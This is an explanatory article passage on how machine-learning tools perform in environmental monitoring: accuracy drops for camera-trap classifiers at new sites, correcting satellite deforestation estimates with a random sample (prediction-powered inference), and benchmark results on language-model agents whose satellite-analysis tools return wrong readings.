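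Overall accuracy can hide most of the drop in a program's performance at new sites. In 2021 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested a program on photographs from 323 camera traps in several countries. Its accuracy fell from 76% at familiar cameras to 72% at new ones, but on a score that gives every species equal weight, it fell from 47 to 31 out of 100. The program still recognised common animals and empty scenes at the new sites, but did much worse on rare species, which are often the reason for setting up the camera.

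Better models score higher, but they still do worse at new cameras than at familiar ones. Sachin Goyal and colleagues reported in 2023 that a larger model, first trained on captioned pictures, scored 60 at familiar cameras and 46 at new ones. Rangers who install a camera at a new site should therefore label some of its first images, including any they can find of the rare species, before they rely on its alerts.

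### Correcting a map with a sample

Governments use satellite maps to report how much forest has been lost, but a map can consistently overestimate or underestimate the loss across a whole country. Checking a random sample of points can correct the total. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published a general version of this method in 2023, called prediction-powered inference, and tried it on deforestation in the Amazon.

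Suppose the model's map shows that 12% of a forest was lost. Experts check 1,000 random points against detailed images and compare each with the map:

correction at a point = truth − map

The correction is −1 where the map wrongly shows loss, +1 where it misses a loss, and 0 where it is right. If the map wrongly shows loss at 41 points and misses it at 21, the average correction is −20/1,000, or −2 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 12% − 2% = 10%.

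The corrections have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the standard error of their average is

0.25 / √1,000 ≈ 0.0079

Twice the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a 95% interval is roughly 8.4% to 11.6%. The map adds no sampling error because it covers the whole forest.

Without the map, the same 1,000 sample points would give an interval of about ±1.9 percentage points, and it would take about 1,440 sample points to match the narrower interval obtained with the map. The map therefore saves around 440 checks. This saving increases with the map's accuracy, and a poor map would save none.

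The method works only if the points are a random sample of the whole forest and the experts label them correctly. If the experts wrongly marked 1% of the intact points as lost, the estimate would be about 0.9 percentage points too high, and the interval would not account for this error.

The corrected total also doesn't show which patches are wrong. In this example, the map shows loss at about 120 of the 1,000 points, and 41 of those are false. An official who fined landowners using the map alone would be wrong about a third of the time, so officials need to check each site before issuing a fine.

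### Agents that choose satellite tools

Newer systems let a language model decide how to analyse satellite data. If a user asks how much of a forest has burned, the agent might select two images, run a program that outlines the burned area, and calculate its size. It can use these tools badly, or use them correctly and still get a wrong result.

*ThinkGeo* (2025) scored agents separately on perception, operation and logic tools, and found repeated tool misuse and calculations that ignored units. In *Earth-Agent* (2025), GPT-5's errors were mainly invalid settings, and it never tried to use a tool that didn't exist. For three open models, nearly 60% of errors came from inventing tools or files, or from failing to recognise when the task was finished. These errors often produce an error message or exhaust the step limit, so a developer can find them in a log.

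A wrong reading from a tool that ran normally is harder to notice. In an example from *RSure-Agent* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to measure the area of small vehicles. The outlining tool included a swimming pool and returned 507 square metres instead of about 33, without reporting an error.

They analysed 1,229 runs on three sets of tasks:

| Task set | Agent's model | Tasks that relied on tool readings | Of these, with a wrong reading | Of those, with a wrong answer that matched the reading |
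|---|---|---|---|---|
| EarthBench | GPT-5 | 88.7% | 22.7% | 82.0% |
| ThinkGeo | GPT-4o | 91.7% | 41.3% | 91.5% |
| TerraLogic | GPT-4o | 88.1% | 39.8% | 93.2% |

Multiplying across each row gives the share of all tasks in which a wrong reading led to a wrong answer: about 17%, 35% and 33%. Based on their published accuracy, the same agents failed 34%, 90% and 74% of tasks. Wrong readings therefore explain roughly 40% to 50% of the failures, and the rest must come from other causes, such as choosing the wrong tool or reasoning badly.

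Liu and colleagues address this by making each tool return evidence with its answer, such as the outline it drew. A separate copy of the model compares the evidence with the image, then accepts the answer, rejects it or asks for more. It also takes into account how well the tool has done on similar tasks. For example, only about a third of calls to the change-detection tool were in tasks that ended with a correct answer, which is discouraging for the use of agents to monitor deforestation.

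These checks cut the share of wrong readings that reached the final answer by 21 to 26 percentage points. Accuracy improved less, and the gains were uneven. With GPT-4o, the full system scored 55.2% on EarthBench, against 45.3% for the earlier agent, but only 26.1% against 25.7% on TerraLogic. With GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model tested, the system scored 70.2% on EarthBench and 33.0% on TerraLogic. The leading models of late 2026 may do better. The checker is the same model as the agent, so it may make the same mistakes about an image.

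None of these tests tracked whether an agent's answer led to an inspection, a fine or a repair. An agency that wants to use an agent for alerts could first run it alongside its analysts for a season without acting on its output. The agency would need to check a random sample of the places the agent cleared as well as the ones it flagged, because checking only the flagged places would not show what the agent had missed.
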